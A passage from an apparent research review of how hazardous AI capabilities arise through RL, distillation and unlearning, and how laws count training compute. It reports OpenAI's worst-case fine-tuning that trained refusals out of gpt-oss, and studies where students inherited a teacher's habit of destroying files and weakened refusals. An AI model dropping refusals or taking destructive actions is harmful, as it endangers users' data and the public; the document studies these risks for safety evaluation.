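Suppose the exploit score is 5% before RL and 72% afterwards. If the copy trained without security tasks reaches 60%, those tasks account for 12 of the 67 points gained, or 18%, and Anthropic's explanation is mostly right. If that copy reaches only 15%, they account for 85%, and the outside researcher is mostly right. Even in that case, the security tasks might have worked only because the model was already a strong programmer. Repeating the experiment from a weaker checkpoint would test that.

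## Is a hazardous capability a product of knowledge and reasoning skill?

The composition view holds that a model learns facts and elementary skills in pretraining, learns to combine them reliably in post-training, and needs both to complete a hazardous task. For example, security training might turn a strong programmer into a capable attacker but not help a weak one. If this view is right, a developer can prevent the hazard by withholding either part, but an outsider can create it by adding the missing part.

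### Five facts and twenty steps

Suppose an abstract task requires a model to recall 5 facts and carry out 20 reasoning steps. If it recalls each fact with probability k and gets each step right with probability s, and all of these are independent, its chance of completing the task is

k⁵ × s²⁰.

| Each fact (k) | Each step (s) | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 7% |
| 0.98 | 0.90 | 11% |
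| 0.90 | 0.98 | 39% |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 60% |

Better reasoning helps far more than better knowledge here, but only because the task has four times as many steps as facts. With 20 facts and 5 steps, the two middle results would swap. A large enough weakness in either knowledge or reasoning would also make the model fail almost every time. If data filtering cut the chance of recalling each fact to 25%, the model would complete the task less than 0.1% of the time, even if it got each step right 98% of the time.

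Real tasks break the independence assumption in several ways. Mistakes often cluster in the same tasks. A model that understands nine tasks in ten perfectly and misreads the tenth gets 90% of steps right and completes 90% of tasks, rather than the 7% expected if its mistakes were independent. Agents can also repair some of their mistakes. The number of steps doesn't fully determine the difficulty either. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained with RL on the number game Countdown mastered solutions that split the work evenly between subtasks before deep, lopsided ones.

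The formula also assumes that a model with all the parts will try to put them together, which isn't always true.

### Teaching the parts before the combination

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this by teaching a model the parts and the combination separately. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters, for example by removing repeated adjacent letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They showed an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the definitions, had it predict the output of single functions, and kept the correct predictions. Then they fine-tuned the model on those answers with the definitions removed from the prompts, so it had to remember what each function did. Training a model on only its own correct answers is called rejection fine-tuning.

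In the second stage, the function definitions stayed hidden. The researchers used some of the functions to train copies of the model in different ways, then tested the copies on combinations of the other functions. RL rewarded only a correct final output.

| Second-stage training | Two functions | Three functions | Four functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Under 25% | Near 0% | Near 0% |
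| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% | Not given |
| RL on pairs | 64% | 27–30% | 15% |

After RL on single functions, the model got about 90% of single-function problems right. If solving a pair only required getting each function right, it would have solved about 81% of pairs (0.9 × 0.9). It solved under 25%, which is strong evidence that combining functions is a separate skill. RL on pairs taught the model much of that skill, which carried over to chains longer than any in training. Scores still fell faster with chain length than multiplying per-function accuracy predicts. By that rule, a score of 64% on pairs implies about 51% on triples.

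On three-function problems, more than half of the earlier model's answers had ignored the combination. RL on pairs also eliminated that error. Most of the remaining failures came from getting a single function wrong, so the main limit was now the model's knowledge of the individual functions.

On five-function problems, the lead over the starting model grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with about 1,000. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests, the gain had shrunk with more attempts.

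The best support for the composition view comes from a transfer test. Yuan and colleagues used RL to train a model only on the string problems, after it had also learned the basics of Countdown. Its accuracy on three-number Countdown problems rose from about 17% to 35%. Another model that received the same string training but never learned the Countdown basics failed completely. The general habit of combining skills helped only when the model already had the elementary skills. Similarly, Zhang, Neubig and Yue's models needed a little pretraining on a second kind of story before RL could extend their skill to it.

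These tasks are artificial, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that real skills have less clear boundaries. Their supervised comparison also uses a weak form of imitation, because the model learned only from its own successes. It might have learned to combine functions from a stronger teacher's demonstrations, as other models learned to act as agents from recorded sessions.

### Does RL need examples of combination?

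Later studies disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills from scratch. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model could solve individual algebra problems but had not been trained on chains of them. RL on chains of three to five problems produced no improvement, but it produced large gains when the earlier supervised fine-tuning included two-part examples. In the program-writing experiments of *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026), a handful of examples that the model couldn't solve by a shortcut taught it to combine operations. RL preserved this ability but didn't extend it to deeper combinations.

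*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* reports the opposite for a model whose whole pretraining set was known. After RL that rewarded only correct final answers, the model solved new problems that its pretrained version rarely solved even when given far more attempts. Rejection fine-tuning helped early on, but its gains then levelled off.

Different starting points for training probably explain some of this disagreement. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) used the same kind of string functions as Yuan and colleagues but began with chains of five. The model never found a correct answer during RL, even with twice as many attempts, so there was nothing to reward. After a short round of supervised training on combined examples, only 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily with RL. Yuan and colleagues had started with pairs, which their model already solved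 occasionally. Starting points don't explain why Ma and Anand saw no new depth after RL, and their result still challenges the stronger claims for RL.

Models also need to practise combining skills in ordinary mathematics. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on each skill in a pair separately, and the models usually failed when a problem required both. *Composition-RL* (2026) instead joined existing problems into pairs, so that the answer to the first became part of the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs solved 69% of three-problem chains, compared with 40% after RL on the original problems.

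### What RL changes in a model's reasoning

RL may add an ability to combine. To see what that ability consists of, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild it from parts in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They sorted the sentences in reasoning models' answers into 5 to 15 kinds of move, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's internal activity, pushes the model towards that move. They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the answer and the reasoning model's activity determined which vector to apply and when.

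They measured the share of the reasoning model's advantage that the hybrid recovered:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

On MATH-500, for example, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1%, the hybrid 81.8% and the RL-trained model 95.8%, so the hybrid closed 60% of the gap between the other two. Across four RL-trained models and three mathematics tests, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average, although the vectors affected only 5–12% of tokens. When the researchers applied a randomly chosen kind of move instead, the share dropped to 20–28% in the two models they checked. For four models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, the hybrids closed only 11% of the gap on average.

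Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use moves it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The first conclusion is plausible but somewhat too strong, because they trained the vectors to make the base model predict the reasoning model's next token, so the vectors may contain some of what RL taught. They acknowledge that the poor result for distilled models could come from a weakness in their method.

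In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a simpler intervention on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The base model succeeded in 10.0% of attempts at 120 AIME problems, and its RL-trained version succeeded in 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions, but used the RL-trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions replaced about 4% of tokens and raised the score to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from RL.

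Part of the effect came from the first word. The RL-trained model usually began with "Alright", and making the base model begin the same way raised its score to 13.2%. But imitating the RL-trained model's other visible habits didn't work. A fixed rule that inserted "Wait" at likely places cut the score to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

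Steps also depend on each other here, because each borrowed token changed what the base model wrote next. Answers became almost twice as long. Four per cent of an average answer is about 250 tokens, so "a few decisions" can still be a lot of guidance. The experiment needed the RL-trained model at every step, and it doesn't show that the base model could have found those choices alone.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a survey of behaviour in seven model families, reports similar results. It found self-correction in 21–55% of reasoning models' answers and 3–15% of comparison models' answers. Planning was about equally common in both groups on two of the tests.

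If these findings hold outside mathematics, RL on harmless tasks could make a model more reliable at hazardous ones, and a developer who searched the RL data for dangerous material would find none. The transfer from string problems to Countdown shows that RL on one task can improve performance on another, but nobody in these studies tested this with a hazardous skill.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous

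Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, come closer to a direct test. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, they tried to raise its biological and cyber capabilities as far as an attacker with a large computing budget could. They started from a nearly finished model, which had already gone through extensive RL, and trained it further with OpenAI's own RL system.

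In biology, the team used extra RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests and to train it to use a web browser while answering questions. Scores rose substantially on several tests. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals, which revealed ability the model already had, and from adding the browser, which gave it access to outside information. The retrained model stayed below the expert baseline at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had created training data specifically for this weakness.

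In cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises. Its score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, by less than the margin of error. Without hints, it completed none of the simulated network attacks. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge: the model mismanaged its time, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches. In the terms of the worked example, the weak factor was the reliability of its steps, and a small amount of security training didn't fix it. (The level of skill is out of date. Eight months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack in some attempts.)

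OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the retrained models did not reach its "High" threshold in either area. For biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats.

Two smaller results help to separate knowledge from reasoning. The team had the model answer biology questions repeatedly and took the most common answer. If its mistakes had been random, this vote should have removed many of them, but accuracy didn't improve. The model had probably learned the same wrong information, or lacked the same fact, in every attempt, so more attempts couldn't help.

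OpenAI roughly halved several biology-related pretraining datasets for gpt-oss, but not for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. After the same training against refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. This need not contradict the evidence that filtering removes knowledge. A model may still learn a fact that appears 50 times in its data instead of 100, whereas researchers in the strongest filtering experiments tried to remove every example.

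### Reasoning and non-reasoning models in biology

The composition view predicts that reasoning training should help more on open-ended tasks than on tests of recall. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) has relevant results, though for medicine rather than hazardous biology. Its developers trained two versions of Google's Gemma 4 31B, one that writes out its reasoning first and one that doesn't. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations, the reasoning version's advantage grew from 0.9 points before the medical training to 9.6 points after. On four multiple-choice tests, the reasoning version's scores changed by less than 0.3 points, while the other version gained up to 2.5. This fits the prediction, although scores already close to their maximum could produce the same pattern.

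A model without reasoning training can do as well as one with it on tests of hazard-related recall. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives WMDP-Bio scores of 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, which doesn't reason before answering, and 86.3% for gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning effort. The two models had different pretraining, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that a test of this kind may reveal little about that effect.

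*SafeRBench* (2025) switched reasoning on and off in Alibaba's Qwen3 models without changing their weights. With reasoning on, the largest model's unsafe answers became more actionable, while mid-sized models refused more often and gave less actionable answers. The test measures ability and willingness together, so neither result shows how much reasoning adds to ability alone.

According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), most reasoning models tested on immunology and infection are general-purpose frontier models. Their strong results, including those of OpenAI's o3 in virology, don't show how much comes from better reasoning and how much from better knowledge. Researchers could get better evidence by applying RL that contains no biology to one base model, removing refusals from the versions before and after RL, and testing both on recall and troubleshooting.

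### Hazards that need only a fact

The composition view explains less when the dangerous part of a task is just finding something out. If a task needs one fact and one reasoning step, and a model gets each right 90% of the time, it succeeds 81% of the time. Raising the step's reliability to 98% only raises the success rate to 88%. Reasoning training has little effect on such a hazard, which depends heavily on what the pretraining corpus contains.

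Wallace and colleagues think many harmful capabilities come from synthesising world knowledge rather than from reasoning, and suggest that restoring the documents OpenAI had filtered out might have added more to these capabilities than their RL did. But synthesis includes selecting the relevant facts from several papers and noticing where they conflict, which is itself a kind of composition, even if it requires no long calculation.

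### Searching instead of remembering

A model with a search tool doesn't need to store every fact, which weakens the idea that pretraining must supply the knowledge. But searching also makes the task longer. Suppose the tool always finds the right fact, and each of the five searches adds two steps, one to choose what to search for and one to interpret the result. The task now needs 30 steps and no recalled facts.

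| Each step | Recalling facts (k = 0.90) | Searching for facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7% | 4% |
| 0.98 | 39% | 55% |

Search makes the unreliable model slightly worse and the reliable one much better. Training that improves reliability therefore makes data filtering less protective, because the model can better use what it finds by searching.

The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* supports the first half of this argument. The test placed the right abstract in the prompt, so it didn't measure whether the models could find it themselves. O'Brien and colleagues also found that circuit breaking could stop filtered models from using hazardous passages in the prompt, but that no combination of defences worked when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

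Models can learn to search at any stage of training. *Search From the Start* (2026) trained a language model from scratch to write search queries when it lacked knowledge, and the benefits lasted through post-training. How much a browser helps depends on the task. In the gpt-oss experiments, browsing was a major source of the gains in biology, but in cybersecurity the model didn't try to browse in 74% of attempts, and what it found helped only 4% of the time.

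People can run the same searches themselves, so a model can help them more by guiding them through the steps. By the same arithmetic, a novice who can look up all five facts but gets each of the 20 steps right only 80% of the time finishes about 1% of the time. If a model's advice raised the success rate on each step to 98%, the novice would finish about 67% of the time. A test of what the model remembers would miss almost all of this help.

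### Skills that nobody wrote down

Some laboratory skill may be missing from every stage of training. Experienced scientists learn by practice how a sample should look or how hard to grind a tissue, and they may never write it down. If no document describes the skill, a model can't learn it in pretraining or find it with a search tool. RL can't reward it without a way to check the result. If a task requires such a step and that step succeeds 10% of the time, the whole task succeeds at most 10% of the time, even if every other step works.

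Wallace and colleagues tried to measure this gap with a new test, TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that weren't available online. They introduced mistakes into each one, described what happened and asked what had gone wrong. Both the original and the retrained gpt-oss did significantly better than other open models. This suggests that a model can work out some unpublished practical knowledge from what it has read, although gpt-oss remained well behind the experts on protocol debugging in general.

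Later models have done much better on a related test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says its model scored 61% on the text-only questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, compared with 31% for human experts. The developers left out the 172 questions that include images, more than half of the test. Even the full test would cover only part of what an experimenter has to do, because whoever wrote each question had already noticed that something was wrong and decided which details mattered. A novice in the lab would have to do both before asking the model anything.

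## What passes from teacher to student in distillation?

A student model can also acquire knowledge and skills from a teacher model through distillation. The student may gain an ability that it didn't learn in pretraining and that its own developer never rewarded.

### Forms of distillation

The simplest method is to have the teacher answer many questions and then fine-tune the student on the answers. Developers often discard bad answers before fine-tuning. When Yang and colleagues trained Nemotron-Cascade 2, they kept only the reasoning that led to correct code for programming problems with test cases. This method needs only the teacher's text, so a developer can use it with a rival's commercial model.

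A developer who has the teacher's probabilities can give the student more information per token. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A written answer shows the student only the token that the teacher happened to choose, while the probabilities show it all three options and their weights. Training can reduce the forward KL divergence,

Σ π_T log(π_T / π_S),

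where π_T is the teacher's probability for a token and π_S is the student's. The student pays a heavy price for neglecting a token that the teacher thinks likely.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher grades it. Yang and colleagues graded only the token y that the student wrote at each position, giving it the advantage

a = log π_T(y) − log π_S(y).

If the student gives a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 60%, the advantage is about +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 2%, the advantage is about −2.3, and training makes it less likely. Unlike GRPO, this method provides a training signal even when every attempt fails.

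This can make training much faster. After 52 steps of on-policy distillation, the model's score on the hard prompts of ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, rose from 71.5 to 85.5. RL on human preferences, starting from the same checkpoint, reached 80.7 after 160 steps. However, one of the teachers had already gone through that kind of RL, and the comparison doesn't count that training.

### Where teachers enter the pipeline

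Distillation can begin in pretraining if the corpus includes text that other models wrote. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) recalls that OpenAI publicised its use of synthetic pretraining data when it released GPT-5. Beren, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, suspects that other Western laboratories also pretrain on text from their own earlier models, but has no inside information.

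Teachers are easier to identify in SFT. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generated the answers for all 2.7 million of Nemotron-Cascade 2's science examples and another 1.1 million on scientific programming. A Qwen coding model generated many of the software-agent sessions, and a DeepSeek model generated the terminal sessions.

Developers use on-policy distillation mainly to merge specialist models. Yang and colleagues merged three teachers, all earlier checkpoints of the same model. The mathematics teacher was the checkpoint saved after SFT, and they credit its skill to the SFT data. Although all three teachers were internal, the merger passed on skill that the model had learned from DeepSeek and OpenAI models.

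*Beam Model Technical Report* describes merging two teachers into one student. One teacher was trained with large-scale RL and the other was trained separately for safety, so the student's abilities and refusals came mostly from different branches of training. The merger might transfer abilities better than refusals, or the reverse, so testing the teachers can't replace testing the student.

### How much ability passes on?

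When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it published an influential comparison of distillation and direct RL. It had trained R1 with RL, then fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. It also applied RL directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. After this training, the model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME problems, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6% without any RL of its own.

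For a small model, then, imitating a strong teacher worked much better than that particular RL run. But the comparison doesn't count the cost of training R1, which was about twenty times larger than the student. It also can't show that imitation would have discovered the reasoning in the first place. DeepSeek had trained an early version of R1 from its base model using RL alone. (The R1 student that Yue and colleagues tested belongs to the same family.)

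Newer results suggest that reasoning passes on more easily than broad knowledge. Nemotron-Cascade 2 and an earlier NVIDIA model, Nemotron 3 Nano, came from the same base model. The newer model scored 87.2 to the older one's 68.3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but only 79.8 to 78.3 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Yang and colleagues, who developed Nemotron-Cascade 2, say its weakness on knowledge tests compared with a Qwen model of similar size shows the importance of better pretraining. But the newer model's training combined distillation with RL, and the older model had also learned from teachers, so these scores don't isolate the effect of distillation.

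Direct measurements of hazardous ability in students seem to be rare. Beam's 61% on practical virology questions is one, because the finished model was distilled from two teachers. We would also need the teachers' scores to know how much of that ability passed through the merger. Li and colleagues' security training may be another case, since fine-tuning on records of agents at work is distillation if another model produced the records. A good test would give the same hazardous tasks to the teacher, the student, and a copy of the student from before distillation.

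### Can filtered knowledge return through a teacher?

Suppose a developer removes hazardous biology from a model's pretraining corpus and then fine-tunes the model on answers from a teacher whose corpus was unfiltered. The most obvious risk is that some answers contain the removed facts. The developer can filter the answers too, but that filter will make the same kinds of errors as any other.

How much of the removed knowledge the student would regain depends on what the developer asks the teacher. If the developer collected 2.7 million science answers of 2,000 tokens each, and one in a thousand touched on the removed subject, those answers would total 5.4 million tokens. That is less than 2% of the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried to retrain their filtered models. Ordinary science questions might therefore restore little, while questions about the removed subject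 could restore much more.

Capabilities may also pass less visibly, through outputs unrelated to them. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), researchers fine-tuned teachers on benchmark questions and then trained students on the teachers' outputs for unrelated tasks. GPQA scores rose for every student, even those trained only on number sequences that the teacher had written. Hidden triggers for refusal, however, passed weakly through written sequences and much more strongly when the student matched the teacher's probabilities.

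This is the closest evidence that knowledge can return through data that doesn't mention it, but it isn't a test of filtered hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* also showed, using false biology papers, that a multiple-choice score can rise for reasons other than learning new facts. A direct test would train one copy of a filtered model on answers from an unfiltered teacher and another copy on answers from a filtered teacher. Both teachers would answer the same questions, and the researchers would remove every answer about biology. A difference in the students' biology scores would then be hard to explain unless knowledge had passed through the remaining answers.

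### Leaving a suppressed ability behind

Distillation can also help remove an ability. Developers can try to suppress an ability in a finished model through unlearning, which trains the model further to do badly on one subject while preserving the rest. However, a few steps of fine-tuning usually bring the ability back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student distilled from an unlearned model would inherit the suppressed ability.

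The first experiment used language models of 100 million parameters, with Korean as the unwanted ability. The researchers trained a bilingual model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an English-only model on just the English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two gave almost identical outputs. They also trained a model with random starting weights to match the same probabilities.

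Finally, the researchers trained all the models on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model relearned the language quickly, while the fresh student learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. Before this training, a tester could hardly have told the models apart by their outputs, even though the formerly bilingual model still had most of what it needed to use Korean.

A developer who wants to remove an ability normally has no English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used three unlearning methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model, and distilled each resulting model into a fresh student. These students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The same approach worked for multiplication and division, though less well when unlearning had damaged the teacher's addition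 and subtraction.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. They set the student's starting weights to

W = (1 − α) W_suppressed + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets its size and α sets how much of the old model to replace. More damage made the removal more durable but the repair more costly. At the strongest settings, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the compute.

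The test on hazardous knowledge was weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Google's Gemma 2 2B and measured its biology and cybersecurity knowledge with WMDP. They set α to 0.25 and β to zero, which only shrank the weights by a quarter, so the student was far from a fresh model. It resisted relearning better than models that had only gone through unlearning, but its MMLU score fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained it too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its original pretraining.

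The best evidence that distillation can durably remove an ability comes from very small models and harmless subjects, and it depends on the student starting afresh. In a merger like the one for Nemotron-Cascade 2, the student and its teachers all descend from the same checkpoint, so an ability hidden in those shared weights could remain in the student even if no teacher displays it.

### Unsafe behaviour in filtered agent records

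A student can also pick up a tendency that its training data never shows. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, using agents that handle files and accounts. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher a habit of deleting things, then had it write 400 short plans for harmless tasks. They discarded every plan that used a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and trained a student on the rest.

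The researchers then gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, in which it could either delete something or take a reversible step. The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. Its rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. These figures come from a revised version of the study, which found smaller effects than the first version.

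Some of the increase did not come from the teacher's habit. A student whose teacher had learned reversible actions in the same format still chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials, and one whose teacher had learned random harmless tasks did so in 16.4%. Dang and colleagues suggest that students learned from the short plans to act immediately instead of investigating.

They therefore also tested the students in a simulated environment where an agent could look around before acting. There, 33.9% of the student's attempts ended with something permanently destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for the student of the reversible teacher. This is better evidence that the teacher's habit itself had passed to the student. In a more realistic test with terminal commands, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

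Stricter filtering did not reduce the average effect. A language model checked the remaining plans for destructive intent and removed one of 1,200. Dang and colleagues couldn't find what transmitted the habit. The filter itself may have done so, because the selection of plans that remain may contain information that no single plan does. But with larger models the filter removed little and the student still picked up the habit, so heavy filtering can't be necessary for the habit to pass on.

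The student had not become more capable. It scored 65.7% on MMLU, compared with 68.4% for the original model, and 73.2% on GSM8K, compared with 70.4%. The original could already delete a file when asked. The student differed in how readily it deleted files when it had a choice, though it still mostly obeyed explicit instructions not to.

König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured a similar effect on refusals. They weakened a teacher's refusals and trained a student only on its answers to harmless questions. A control student learned from the unaltered teacher. They calculated

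transfer ratio = (student − control student) / (altered teacher − original teacher),

using the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered. For the most strongly altered Qwen teacher, this was (60 − 6) / (92 − 4), or about 0.61. The highest ratio for Llama was 0.32. Both models had only 7 billion parameters, and a single language model judged the answers. Still, the Qwen student answered ten times as many harmful requests as the control without having learned anything about their subjects.

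A student model can learn a teacher's abilities without picking up its tendencies to the same degree. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) found training choices that passed on a teacher's mathematical skill but much less of an unrelated preference.

### Abilities from another company's model

When a student model gets an ability from its teacher, the training that produced that ability may have happened at another company. A Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Examining only the researchers' own training runs would miss part of where those systems' abilities came from.

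In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often using intermediaries to get around regional restrictions, and that distillation was the core of their development. The skills they list include reasoning, software engineering and agentic work, which offensive cyber skill also draws on.

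China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as common practice, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry added that American companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron-Cascade 2. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar response from the foreign ministry.

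Even if distillation took place, sources disagree about how much it explains. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), another Reuters report, cites a US official's view that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A distillation project may also need little data. In one case the report describes, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model.

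Some of the agencies' details are doubtful. Their list of teachers for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out months after R1. They also say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but the AI researcher natolambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks the timing makes any such influence unlikely. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* discusses earlier accusations by Anthropic. It judges DeepSeek's use of Claude too small to matter, but describes much broader use by Moonshot AI, with over 3.4 million exchanges, and MiniMax, with over 13 million.

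Beren and natolambert both argue that distillation matters mainly in mid-training and SFT, where it gives a model its first examples of a skill. Both say that RL on the model's own attempts then produces much of the final performance. Beren thinks losing access to American models would not slow Chinese developers much, because they could collect examples from human experts or have a model learn from its own best answers. Natolambert thinks a teacher helps most when a model moves into a new subject.

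The amount of text fits their account of where distillation happens. Ten billion tokens would be 0.03% of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining data, but more than ten times the larger set of agent sessions used for fine-tuning in *daVinci-Dev*. The effect could still be large, because RL needs occasional successes to reinforce. If a teacher's examples made those successes possible for a hard skill, nearly all the improvement would appear during RL, even though RL would have failed without the examples. Beren replies that a lack of first successes rarely holds RL back, and that the variety and quality of the training tasks matter more.

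A developer could measure the teacher's contribution by repeating its post-training with the foreign answers replaced by the same amount of data from its own models. Outsiders have much less evidence. Natolambert explains that Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude because they were trained on Claude's text, but this is weak evidence of how much skill they gained from it. Skill can also pass through more than one teacher. If the US agencies are right about DeepSeek, some of Nemotron-Cascade 2's mathematical skill may have passed from one American model to a Chinese model and then to another American one.

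## How do laws count the compute of a multi-stage model?

Laws on the most powerful AI models mostly use training compute to decide which models they cover. Counting that compute was fairly simple when pretraining used nearly all of it. Developers now spread compute across several stages, branches and teacher models, so the total depends on which of these the law counts.

### Why regulators chose compute

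Laws use compute as a measure partly because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, when testing is not yet possible. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the further reason that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, though they also call it an imperfect proxy for capability.

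The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission describes this threshold as a way to capture the most advanced models. At the time, a handful of companies made such models, and training one cost tens of millions of euros, so the threshold excluded most developers.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) sets out the assumptions behind this approach. Very large pretraining runs need scarce chips and energy, which regulators can track. Scaling laws also let regulators predict roughly how capable a model will be from its compute and data. If most of a model's ability comes from one planned run, a regulator can prepare before the model is finished.

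This is less true of RL, because a developer can decide late how much of it to do, as the Olmo 3 team did. The Commission's guidelines partly allow for this. Developers must estimate their total compute before the large pretraining run begins, and those who expect to stay under the threshold must keep monitoring it for as long as the model is in use.

### Four definitions

| Law | Threshold | Compute that counts | Status in December 2026 |
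|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Compute used to train the model | No longer in force since January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Cumulative compute, including some data generation | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Original run, fine-tuning, RL and other material modifications | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Same as California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

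The US order also covered data centres above a certain size, which Caputo gives as 10²⁰ operations (per second). At full speed, such a centre would perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. The order didn't explain how to add up compute from separate stages. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office.

California's definition is more explicit. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes compute from the original training run and from the developer's later fine-tuning, RL or other material modifications. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

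New York's law was broader at first. The version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, as well as any model distilled from one of them. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that the March 2026 amendments removed the cost test and the distillation clause and copied California's definition almost word for word. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* counts the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* still showed that definition on 14 November 2026.

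Congress could still override both state laws. Cooley reported in March 2026 that the White House was urging it to override state AI laws.

The EU has the most detailed rules. The Commission's general principle is that developers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model’s capabilities". That includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even discarded samples. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. If it merges several sets of weights, the compute used to train each set counts too.

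Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, developers can leave out compute used for safety testing, failed experiments, generating publicly accessible synthetic data, and training reward models or the teacher model used in distillation. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

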